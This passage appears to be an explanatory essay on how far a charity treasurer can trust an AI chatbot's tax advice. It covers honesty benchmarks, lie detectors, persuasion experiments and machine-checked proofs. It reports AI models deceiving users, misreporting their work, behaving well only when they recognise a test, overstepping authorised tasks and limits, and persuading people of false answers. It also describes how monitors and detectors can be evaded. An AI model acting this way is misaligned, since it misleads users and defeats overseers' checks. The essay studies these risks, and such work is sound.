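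MASK honesty scores have since risen. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, gives Claude Mythos Preview a score of 95.4%, level with the best earlier Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lie rate corresponds to a score of 73.4%. If Anthropic ran the test the same way as Ren and colleagues, lying under pressure fell between these two models from more than a quarter of examples to fewer than one in twenty.

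Using 95.4% as *h* in the formula would be a mistake. Most of MASK's examples pressure a model to say something false, while the treasurer only asks a question, so her model is probably honest more than 95.4% of the time. On the other hand, the score counts a model as not lying when it evades the question or shows no consistent belief, so a model that refused every request would get 100%. MASK also ignores misleading omissions, so a chatbot that correctly described an exemption but left out the exception that made the grant taxable would not lose any points.

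Automatic marking also adds some uncertainty. It agreed with Ren and colleagues' hand labels in 86.4% of 150 examples. The 13.6% disagreement rate is higher than the lie rate now reported for the best models, so small differences between high scores mean little.

### Asking the model to own up

A model could also report on its own conduct. OpenAI lists "confessions" among the methods it might use to monitor future models. A model would be trained to state, separately from its answer, whether it broke an instruction, cut a corner or claimed something it couldn't support. The trainers need to reward this statement for being true, however they rated the original answer, because the model would learn to admit nothing if an admission lowered the reward for the answer.

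There is some evidence that models can report their own lies. When Ren and colleagues asked models about their false statements, the models' accounts supported the finding that they had lied. But a model that can admit to lying may not do so. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task in which it falsified a small number of data labels. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

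Trainers can reward a confession only if they can check whether it is true, so the training will work best on misconduct they already know how to detect. A model also can't confess to a mistake it hasn't recognised, such as a wrong rule about grants that it believes is right. A confession would help the treasurer most on matters such as whether the model opened the guidance it cited.

### Looking for dishonesty inside the model

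Researchers can examine a model's activations instead of asking it questions. They record the activations while the model makes statements the researchers know to be honest or dishonest, and train a simple program to tell the two groups apart. The program then scores each new statement. This approach assumes that a model's internal states differ when it is being dishonest, which some evidence supports. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analysis of its internals suggested it registered those actions as transgressions while carrying them out.

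Researchers can also try to make a model more honest by altering its activations. Ren and colleagues got a partial improvement this way, and *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* develops the same idea.

Even a mediocre detector could be useful. Suppose the model makes 10,000 claims, 300 of them dishonest, and a detector catches half of the dishonest claims but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. About three-quarters of the 635 flagged claims are false alarms, so a flag is poor evidence that the model lied. But only 150 of the 9,365 unflagged claims are dishonest. With *a* at 99% and *b* at 50%, as before, 98.2% of the unflagged claims are true, just above the treasurer's threshold. A user could send the flagged claims to an accountant and rely on the rest.

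The calculation depends on the detector working as well in ordinary use as it did in the laboratory, which is hard to establish. Researchers get many of their examples of dishonesty by instructing a model to lie, and a detector built on those examples may have learned to recognise the instruction. It could then miss a model that subtly misleads people without being told to. Developers might also be tempted to train a model until the detector no longer flags it, which could teach the model forms of dishonesty that the detector doesn't detect. In any case, the treasurer has no access to a commercial chatbot's activations, so somebody else would have to run the detector and publish how well it works.

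Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can read it for signs of dishonesty, such as a decision to leave out an inconvenient rule. Ren and colleagues point out that this test won't work for every model, because some developers censor the reasoning or keep it private. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less reliable than monitoring its predecessor's was, and that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

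### What developers reported in autumn 2026

OpenAI ran two tests of deception on GPT-6 Astra. The first used coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into misreporting its work, for example by claiming to have verified something it hadn't. The older GPT-5.6 Sol misreported four times as often as Astra. The second gave the model a task that would normally need a web search, but with a broken search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the broken tool ten times as often as Astra. GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra that OpenAI covered in an appendix later in September, did better than Astra on both tests. GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol on the first test and nearly sixteen times as often on the second.

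These are large improvements, but the treasurer can't get a value for *h* from a ratio. A tenfold drop could take a failure rate from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI also warns that the coding tasks were selected to elicit dishonesty, so the rates shouldn't match those in ordinary use. It ran both tests without the standing instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products, which is another reason to expect lower rates in those products.

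For a more realistic measure, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' past work and had both models complete the final step of each in a simulation. An automatic monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour on 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of the older model's. This category includes overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success, along with faults unrelated to honesty. OpenAI calls more serious misbehaviour very rare, with 34 flags for Astra and 73 for the older model. The treasurer has more reason to worry about the minor faults, since a slightly overconfident answer about tax could cost her £10,000.

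Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports mixed results. The two are the same model with different safeguards. The model was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When a product's operator instructed it to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the falsehood to be fairly harmless.

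So a model can become more honest about its own work and less honest when it speaks for someone else, and a single honesty score would hide this. The treasurer should therefore also consider who runs the chatbot. A tax firm's assistant may use the same model as a general chatbot but have instructions that favour the firm's services. She can't see those instructions, and a falsehood that the model treats as harmless may determine what she writes on her return.

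Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best results so far on an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, but that rating has little bearing on whether the model slants an answer about a grant. METR (2026), an outside research organisation that evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release, studied how much the model might speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment, which would include its honesty.

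Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the model's planned October release. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

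The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Jain said the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original news report didn't identify. Without the figures, outsiders can't tell how much honesty had declined. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had improved in another respect, as it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. This fits the suspicion that rewarding a model for completing tasks can make its reports less honest, though OpenAI had not yet established the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company planned to investigate, keep the same base model for later versions and use training that rewards the right behaviour.

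The decision is evidence that a developer will sometimes act on a bad honesty result, even at considerable sacrifice. It also shows how quickly such results can become outdated. OpenAI published Astra's fourfold and tenfold improvements in early September, and by the end of the month it had a more deceptive successor.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests share a weakness. A model might recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave well only during the test. For this reason, MASK (2025) avoided placeholder names such as "ABC Company", which make a request look like a test.

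Recent models often recognise when they are being tested. In Apollo's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. The rates in OpenAI's simulation were lower, at 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but well above the 0.76% in the original work. Apollo, which had only three days for its evaluation, concluded that because Astra was so often aware of being tested, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

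On the labelling task, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose Astra mentioned the test in 41.1% of its runs and behaved well in those only for that reason. If it would otherwise have falsified labels as often as in the remaining runs, its rate would have been about 0.29%, still far below the older model's 36%. Test awareness that the model puts in writing therefore can't explain much of the improvement, unless it appears in the runs in which falsifying labels was most tempting.

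A model's unwritten awareness of being tested could explain far more, because nobody knows how many runs it affects. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested and did not always express it. Even expressed awareness is hard to count. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about that model, reports that one measure showed more awareness than in recent models, that another showed less, and that Anthropic seemed confident the second was wrong.

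OpenAI offers three replies. When it left out every simulated task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than the older model, though the remaining tasks could include some that a model recognised as tests without saying so. OpenAI also measured how realistic its simulation was by showing a judging model pairs of real and simulated work. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time, when 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Finally, OpenAI designed several of its tests after Astra's training had ended, so Astra can't have practised on them, though it could still recognise them as tests.

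Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, since a model that thinks its environment isn't real may be careless in ways it wouldn't be with a real user. The UK's AI Security Institute faced this problem when GPT-6.1 Astra attacked forbidden targets in a simulated exercise. Astra had often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and the institute couldn't yet determine how much this had influenced its actions. Even so, failing an honesty test, as Astra failed OpenAI's, is usually more informative than passing one, because a model that recognises the test has an obvious way to pass it.

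Monitoring models in real use partly avoids the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around restrictions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and other, even rarer, lapses occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. But monitoring catches only the errors that a monitor can identify. A monitor can detect a false claim about permissions by comparing it with the record, but it may miss a confident misstatement of tax law.

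For claims that an expert can check, a spot check shared among many charities is a better reply. If the organisers choose which answers to mark only after the charities have received them, the model cannot adjust its answers according to which ones will be checked. The sample would also reflect how treasurers really use the model, including their hopeful wording and any instructions from the company that runs the chatbot.

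## Telling warranted trust from the effect of persuasion

Suppose the treasurer questions the model for fifteen minutes and becomes certain that the grant is not taxable. The model has named an exemption, answered each of her doubts and explained why the trustee who used to work in a tax office is mistaken. She could be certain because the answer is right or because the model is good at convincing people, and she would feel the same either way.

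To tell these apart, she has to ask whether she would still have believed the grant was tax-free if it had been taxable. A belief is warranted if the process that led to it would probably not have done so had the belief been false. Asking the accountant meets this standard, because he would probably have found the rule that makes the grant taxable and told her. Her conversation with the model meets it only if the model would probably have failed to convince her of a wrong answer.

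### How much it means to be convinced

This can be put in terms of odds. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. When someone is convinced of a claim, the odds that it is true change as follows:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(convinced | true) / P(convinced | false)

How much a listener should trust a claim after being convinced of it depends on how often the persuader convinces her of true claims compared with false ones. If she finds 80% of true claims convincing and 20% of false ones, being convinced multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four, which raises a 50% chance to 80%. If the persuader convinces her 95% of the time whether the claim is true or false, the odds don't change, and she should still think the claim has a 50% chance of being true, however certain she feels.

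The treasurer's model chose which answer to defend, which is also evidence that the answer is correct. If the model is right on 95% of questions like hers, the odds are 19 to 1 in the answer's favour before she reads the explanation. To rely on the answer without asking the accountant, she needs 98% confidence, or odds of 49 to 1, so finding the explanation convincing would have to multiply the odds by about 2.6. That is impossible if the model's explanations could convince her of more than 39% of false answers, even if they convinced her of every true one.

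### How often models convince people of true and false answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates. In four experiments, people answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. Each person then exchanged messages with an adviser about five of the questions and answered them again. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The researchers allowed the models to lie. They also chose which answer the adviser argued for, so the results show the effect of persuasion alone.

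The rates below come from conversations where the adviser disagreed with the person's original answer. The last two columns show the results of applying the odds formula to these rates.

| Adviser | Convinced people of true answers | Convinced people of false answers | Odds multiplied by | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, all experiments | 81% | 71% | 1.14 | 53% |
| GPT-5, fourth experiment | 78% | 63% | 1.24 | 55% |
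| Other participants, fourth experiment | 65% | 33% | 1.97 | 66% |

A persuader's truth advantage is how much further it moves people when arguing for true claims than for false ones. GPT-5 convinced more people than the human advisers did, but its truth advantage was smaller, so its success was weaker evidence that it was right. However, the samples were small. GPT-5's truth advantage fell just short of statistical significance, and the difference between its advantage and the humans' could easily have been due to chance.

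If these rates applied to the treasurer, being convinced by GPT-5 would raise her 95% to only 95.9%, so she should still pay the accountant. Remaining unconvinced would be stronger evidence. GPT-5 failed to convince people of 22% of true answers and 37% of false ones, so a failure would lower a 50% chance that an answer is true to 37%.

The truth advantage was also larger among people who were surer of their original answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that it was about one percentage point for people who were 50% sure and 17 points for those who were 90% sure. People who were confident and right were hard to talk out of their answer, while people who were unsure accepted true and false answers about equally often. The treasurer is asking because she is unsure, so she can expect the truth advantage to give her little protection.

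People who rated themselves more expert in a subject gave better answers at first but were no better at resisting persuasion. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", though, so this is weak evidence about real experts. People who liked thinking hard about problems resisted somewhat better. Advisers whose first message flattered the other person succeeded more often, even after the researchers allowed for how that person had opened the conversation.

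Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and might have been more careful with money at stake. But *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found a similar pattern among people taking a quiz for a reward. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans who had a financial incentive to persuade, both when it argued for right answers, which raised quiz-takers' accuracy, and when it argued for wrong ones, which lowered it.

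### Persuading with many claims

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI and human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four studies, people rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives each group's effect in points, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

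| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then used about 50% more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

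AI was also better at persuading people to give money. In the fourth study, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6p compared with the unrelated chat, while AI increased it by 21.3p.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote an average of 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while differences in the number of accurate claims accounted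 for 75%. The limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't prove that the number of claims was the cause.

The researchers had instructed the models to persuade by providing information, which Hackenburg's earlier study in *Science* (2025) had found to be the most effective strategy. If false claims persuade people about as well as true ones, training a model to be as persuasive as possible can make it less accurate, because the developer will reward it for making more claims and has little reason to make it leave out the doubtful ones.

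People were very bad at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at just 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, so it accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in that sense. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were. These results suggest that the treasurer's feeling of having learned a lot, and lack of suspicion, would be weak evidence that the model can be trusted.

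These policies had no agreed right answer, so the study can't provide a truth advantage for the odds formula, but it does show how long persuasion lasts. When the researchers followed up five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. No effect on donations remained after about four and a half months. But the treasurer will file her return long before the effect of a conversation wears off.

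### Arguing for conspiracy theories

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied claims that were mostly false. Each of 2,724 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

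| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o raised belief in a theory about as much as it lowered it, and its ordinary safeguards made no noticeable difference. Debunking did produce more very large changes. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory, and 8% moved that far towards it. But people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. In the same experiment, trust in AI rose more among people who had heard the case for the theory (0.51 points on a seven-point scale) than among those who had heard the case against it (0.37 points).

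The accuracy instruction worked partly because the model didn't always carry out its task. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, often because it started out arguing for the theory but turned against it as it presented the facts. Even when it did promote the theory, its effect was 67% smaller than the standard model's without the instruction. Costello and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could identify which of its claims were false, since it left them out when told to.

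Some of the remaining effect seems to come from paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are each true. A model can emphasise suggestive facts, leave out their context or place two facts side by side so that they imply something false. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 8 to 13 points, depending on the experiment.

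A model could mislead the treasurer about her grant in the same way. It could tell her, truthfully, that most grants to charities are tax-free, that the exemption is still in force and that similar charities have used it, but leave out that the exemption doesn't cover payments made in return for services, such as the training days her charity has promised the funder. A spot check of the separate sentences would find no mistakes, so anyone who checks the model's answers also has to work out whether the grant is taxable.

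Paltering may be most common when a model has to avoid outright falsehoods. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, which allowed lying, only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones. Their human raters also often disagreed about which statements were misleading, so paltering is hard to measure and would be hard to train out of a model.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and developers have released several generations of models since. Newer models might refuse to promote a conspiracy theory, or might promote it more persuasively. The results show that a capable model can be as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones, and that an instruction can make it more persuasive when arguing for true ones. They don't show how today's models behave without such an instruction.

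### Arguing with the model

In all these experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade people. The treasurer's chatbot probably has no such instruction, but it might still try to persuade her when she questions its answer. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* reports on 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, many of which questioned the model's suggestions. GPT-4 first responded with more statistics supporting its recommendation. When the consultants pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. If they still weren't satisfied, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with them.

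The study has several weaknesses. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the number of consultants at 244, perhaps because only 72 of them tried to check the model's work. Stephen Downes, a writer on education and technology, objects that the study used the 2023 version of GPT-4 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. He says that if he were a business student, he might also defend his approach against a professor. If there was no correct answer, GPT-4's persistence doesn't show that it was defending mistakes.

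Arguing with a model is still a poor check, whether it defends its answer or gives way. Its response is informative only to the extent that it differs between right and wrong answers. Suppose a model stands by 90% of its right answers when challenged, and by 80% of its wrong ones. If the treasurer challenges an answer that is 95% likely to be right, the probability rises only to about 95.5% if the model defends it, and falls to about 90% if the model gives way.

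Jones and colleagues found that the models abandoned their position in 8% of the conversations in which they argued for a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they argued for a true one. A model's retreat was therefore strong evidence that its answer was false, but retreats were too rare to be a useful check. All of them came from GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 never gave way in 702 conversations. The researchers had told the models to hold their positions, so a chatbot without that instruction may give way more often, and may also abandon correct answers.

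Each challenge also gives the model another chance to persuade her. She will do better to ask which page of guidance supports the answer, and then read that page, than to ask whether the model is sure. The consultant study recommends checking facts outside the chat. It also suggests using other AI models to criticise the answer, but different models often make the same mistakes.

### Tests a user can run

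The tests below are inferences from these studies, which didn't try them out as ways for users to protect themselves.

The treasurer can open a new conversation, give the model the same facts and ask for the best case that the grant *is* taxable. If she finds that case convincing too, the model can convince her of a false answer on this question, because the two cases can't both be right. She should then disregard how convinced she feels and go by the model's record.

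It is harder to know what to conclude if only the original case convinces her. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models persuade better when they argue for what they already believe. A weak case for the other side may therefore show only that the model doesn't believe it, which she could already tell from its answer. If the model has learned a wrong rule, it will probably argue better for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues warn that their own results have this problem, since the models would usually have given the true answer anyway. However, their results with human advisers suggest that truth has some advantage of its own. The advisers argued about as successfully for a true answer when they had got the question wrong themselves (57%) as when they had got it right (55%).

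She should also be careful about comparing how well the two cases are written. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found that arguments against a model's beliefs tended to get higher ratings for quality, even though they were less persuasive. It also found that the second debater had an advantage when the two spoke in turn, so the case she reads last may seem better than it is. (Researchers have also tried having two models debate in front of a judge, mainly for questions that people can't check directly.)

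She could instead ask for a one-word answer and judge it only by the model's record on similar questions. Jones and colleagues compared the effect of conversing with an assistant to that of reading a single line from it asserting which answer was correct. In the last round, the assistant always argued against an answer the participant had confidently got right. It changed people's minds 42% of the time in conversation and 17% of the time with the single line. Even when it had been wrong in all four earlier rounds and people had been told so, it changed their minds 21% of the time in conversation and 6% with the single line. The explanation seems to have distracted some people from the assistant's bad record.

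But a one-word answer leaves out discussion that can help people recognise the better answer. Discussion seems to have helped in earlier rounds, on questions where people were fairly confident and nobody told them the correct answers. Conversation convinced them of 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones, whereas the single line convinced them of 25% and 32%. The treasurer knows her contract well, so she may notice that the model has overlooked the training days, but only if she reads its explanation. She can get the one-word answer first, decide how much to rely on it, and then read the explanation for facts she can check.

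Setting the standard before the conversation begins also helps. She could write down that she will skip the accountant only if she has evidence that the model is right more than 98% of the time on such questions, or finds official guidance that clearly covers her grant. Otherwise a good explanation might persuade her to accept less evidence than she would have wanted beforehand. If she later changes the standard, she should be able to name a new fact that justifies the change, such as a lower penalty than she had assumed.

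Waiting is the weakest of these tests. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect of persuasion fades over months, but their results don't show that it fades overnight. Waiting would help her tell true from false only if false beliefs faded faster than true ones. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth might have an advantage in producing lasting changes of belief, but say that this needs further research. Waiting overnight is still useful if she spends some of the time reading the guidance.

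### If experts stop trusting arguments

Experts have more reason than the treasurer to trust their own sense that an argument is good. If a tax barrister finds an argument about an exemption convincing, that is some evidence that it is correct, because she would notice the flaws in many bad ones. This lets experts adopt strange new ideas when the arguments for them are good enough. Some people worry that a superhumanly persuasive AI would take this ability away. If it could convince experts of false claims as easily as true ones, they would be right to stop treating their conviction as evidence, and their fields would advance more slowly.

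The odds formula shows why the harm would be greatest for new ideas. Suppose a scientist gives a surprising hypothesis a 10% chance of being true. If arguments convince her of 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones, a convincing argument raises her estimate to 31%, which is enough to justify an experiment. If the arguments come from a persuader that can convince her of 90% of true hypotheses and 75% of false ones, her estimate rises only to about 12%. She would be right to ignore most such arguments, including the correct ones.

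The results on claims suggest that an AI can be more persuasive without being more knowledgeable. A model that produces many plausible claims very quickly could be extremely persuasive without knowing more than the experts it was talking to. This weakens the argument that experts' judgment would no longer matter much because an AI this persuasive would also know more than any human expert.

Experts often don't have to rely on their sense that an argument is good. A mathematician can check each step of a proof, and a chemist can repeat an experiment. A proof that passes such a check is just as good even if a very persuasive model wrote it. Persuasion is a more serious worry in fields such as history, law and policy, where people have to weigh many considerations and no single step settles the question. Experts there might still learn from arguments whose sources they can check, but they would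 have to give less weight to their overall impression of an argument.

There is little evidence yet on whether experts are losing this ability. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about an issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, which suggests that knowledge helps a little. To test this directly, researchers could give specialists sound and unsound arguments in their own field, all written by a persuasive model, and measure how often each kind convinced them.

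### An adviser with a good record

Others think the greater danger is a useful adviser that people have good reason to trust. Suppose the charity has used the same model for two years, and it has been right about invoices, payroll and hundreds of small tax questions. If it then gives a false answer about a £1,000,000 grant, it may not need rhetorical skill to persuade the treasurer, because she will believe it for the same reason she believed its earlier answers.

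Jones and colleagues found on a small scale that an assistant's good record made a false claim more convincing. In one experiment, after several rounds, the assistant argued against an answer that the participant had confidently got right. Some participants had been told after each earlier round whether the assistant was correct. Among them, it talked 67% out of their correct answer if it had been right four times, compared with 21% if it had been wrong four times. Participants were reasonable to consider the record, but four answers were very little evidence for giving up an answer they were confident about.

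The tests for persuasion don't help much here. If the treasurer asks for a one-word answer and judges it by the model's record, she will rely on it, because the record is good. But a deceptive model, or one instructed by somebody who wanted to exploit the charity, would have reason to lie only when a lie was worth a lot. Two years of correct answers about payroll would then be little evidence that its answer to the £1,000,000 question is true. This is another reason, besides the harm a mistake could do, to check the most important claims independently however good the general record is.

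Human advisers have biases too, and organisations usually consult several of them to compensate. This works for AI only if the other sources are separate. If the same model also drafts the trustee's memo and summarises the official guidance, the treasurer may think she has three sources that agree when she has only one. She should read the guidance itself, and ask the trustee what he thinks before he consults the model.

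### Persuading people of the truth

Persuasion can also improve people's beliefs. Arguments from GPT-4o reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11 to 13 points. After a version of GPT-4o without safeguards had promoted a theory, Costello and colleagues told people that it had misled them and had a model correct the false claims. Their belief then fell to almost 6 points below its starting level. To help a treasurer who wrongly believes that charities never pay tax, a model has to be able to change the treasurer's mind.

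Suppose 1,000 treasurers each have an answer to a question about their own grants, and half of them are right. If a model that is right 95% of the time convinces all of them, 950 will end up with the right answer. If it convinces only half of them, chosen at random, about 725 will. So a model that is usually right does more good if it is more persuasive, even if it is just as persuasive when it is wrong. But the 50 treasurers it misleads when it convinces everyone could not tell from how convinced they felt that they had been misled.

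The benefit depends on the model arguing for the answer its evidence supports. If the company running the chatbot instructed it to give the reassuring answer in 1,000 cases where that answer was false, every treasurer would be wrong with the fully persuasive model, while about 250 would be right with the model that convinced only half.

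## Claims that no one can check directly

Every spot check needs someone who can establish the right answer. The accountant can do this for the tax question, but he can't look up the answers to other questions the treasurer asks the model, such as whether the funder will renew the grant next year or whether a small charity should depend on grants at all.

When someone can't check a claim directly, the alternatives depend on what evidence remains. Events will settle some claims, such as whether a funder will renew a charity's grant. A computer can settle others, such as whether a payroll program ever pays anyone less than the hourly rate typed into it. Some claims would take more of an expert's time than any small charity could pay for. Others have no agreed test. If two experienced trustees disagree about whether a charity should live on grants, no document or experiment will show which of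 them is right. Much of philosophy also lacks an agreed test, as does, for now, the question of whether a planned AI system would be safe.

### Claims that events will settle

Nobody can check a forecast when a model makes it, but people can score it once the outcome is known, so forecasts can build a track record. A common method counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between that number and the stated probability. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. This method rewards honesty because a model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate. If a model estimates that an event is 70% likely, its expected score is 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.29 if it exaggerates its confidence and reports 99%.

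The record grows slowly, though. Suppose a model makes ten unrelated forecasts for the coming year, each at 90%, and at least eight come true. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance of doing this well, but one that is right only 80% of the time has a 68% chance. If the treasurer thought the two equally likely at the start, the year's results raise the chance that she has the better forecaster from 50% to 58%, and by then the company has probably replaced the model.

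Testers can check a model's forecasts without waiting by asking about events that have already happened, but only if the model has no access to the outcomes. A model whose training text includes last year's election result can recall it instead of predicting it, and a model with web search can look it up.

A forecasting record is also a biased sample, because it includes only questions that get a clear answer soon. It can include whether the funder will announce a renewal by 31 March, but not whether the charity would have done better to refuse a grant it accepted, because no one can observe what would have happened if it had refused. Most strategic advice concerns questions of the second kind, so a good forecasting record covers only part of what the treasurer wants advice about. A forecast can also make itself come true. If the model says the funder won't renew the grant, and the treasurer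 therefore doesn't apply, the forecast will be correct.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can check a mathematical claim straight away. In the programming language Lean, an author writes out a theorem and every step of its proof, and a program checks that each step follows. The result doesn't depend on whether the author is honest, persuasive or even human.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. He said he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later two organisations that support Lean and its shared library of mathematics certified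 that the proof was correct. They ran several independent checking programs, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. They also ran the checks on an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code.

The two organisations certified the statement as well as the proof, but people still have to judge the statement themselves. A proof that a payroll program follows a certain set of tax rates can be flawless but useless to the treasurer because the rates are last year's. She would need to read the theorem, which might be ten lines long, but could let the computer check the ten million lines of proof.

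OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory shows how much can depend on those few lines. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and part of a prize problem is to prove that it exists in a mathematically rigorous sense. OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had done this. Five outside physicists then checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they said they were satisfied. They did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that under the official description of the problem, the kind of existence OpenAI proved doesn't count unless the solver also proves further properties, which OpenAI had not done. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped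 write that description, nevertheless called the proof a very important milestone. A checking program can't settle this disagreement because it is about what the theorem amounts to.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written explanation beside it is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, along with a faulty proof that factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This factorisation is wrong because at *x* = 0 it equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean code passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

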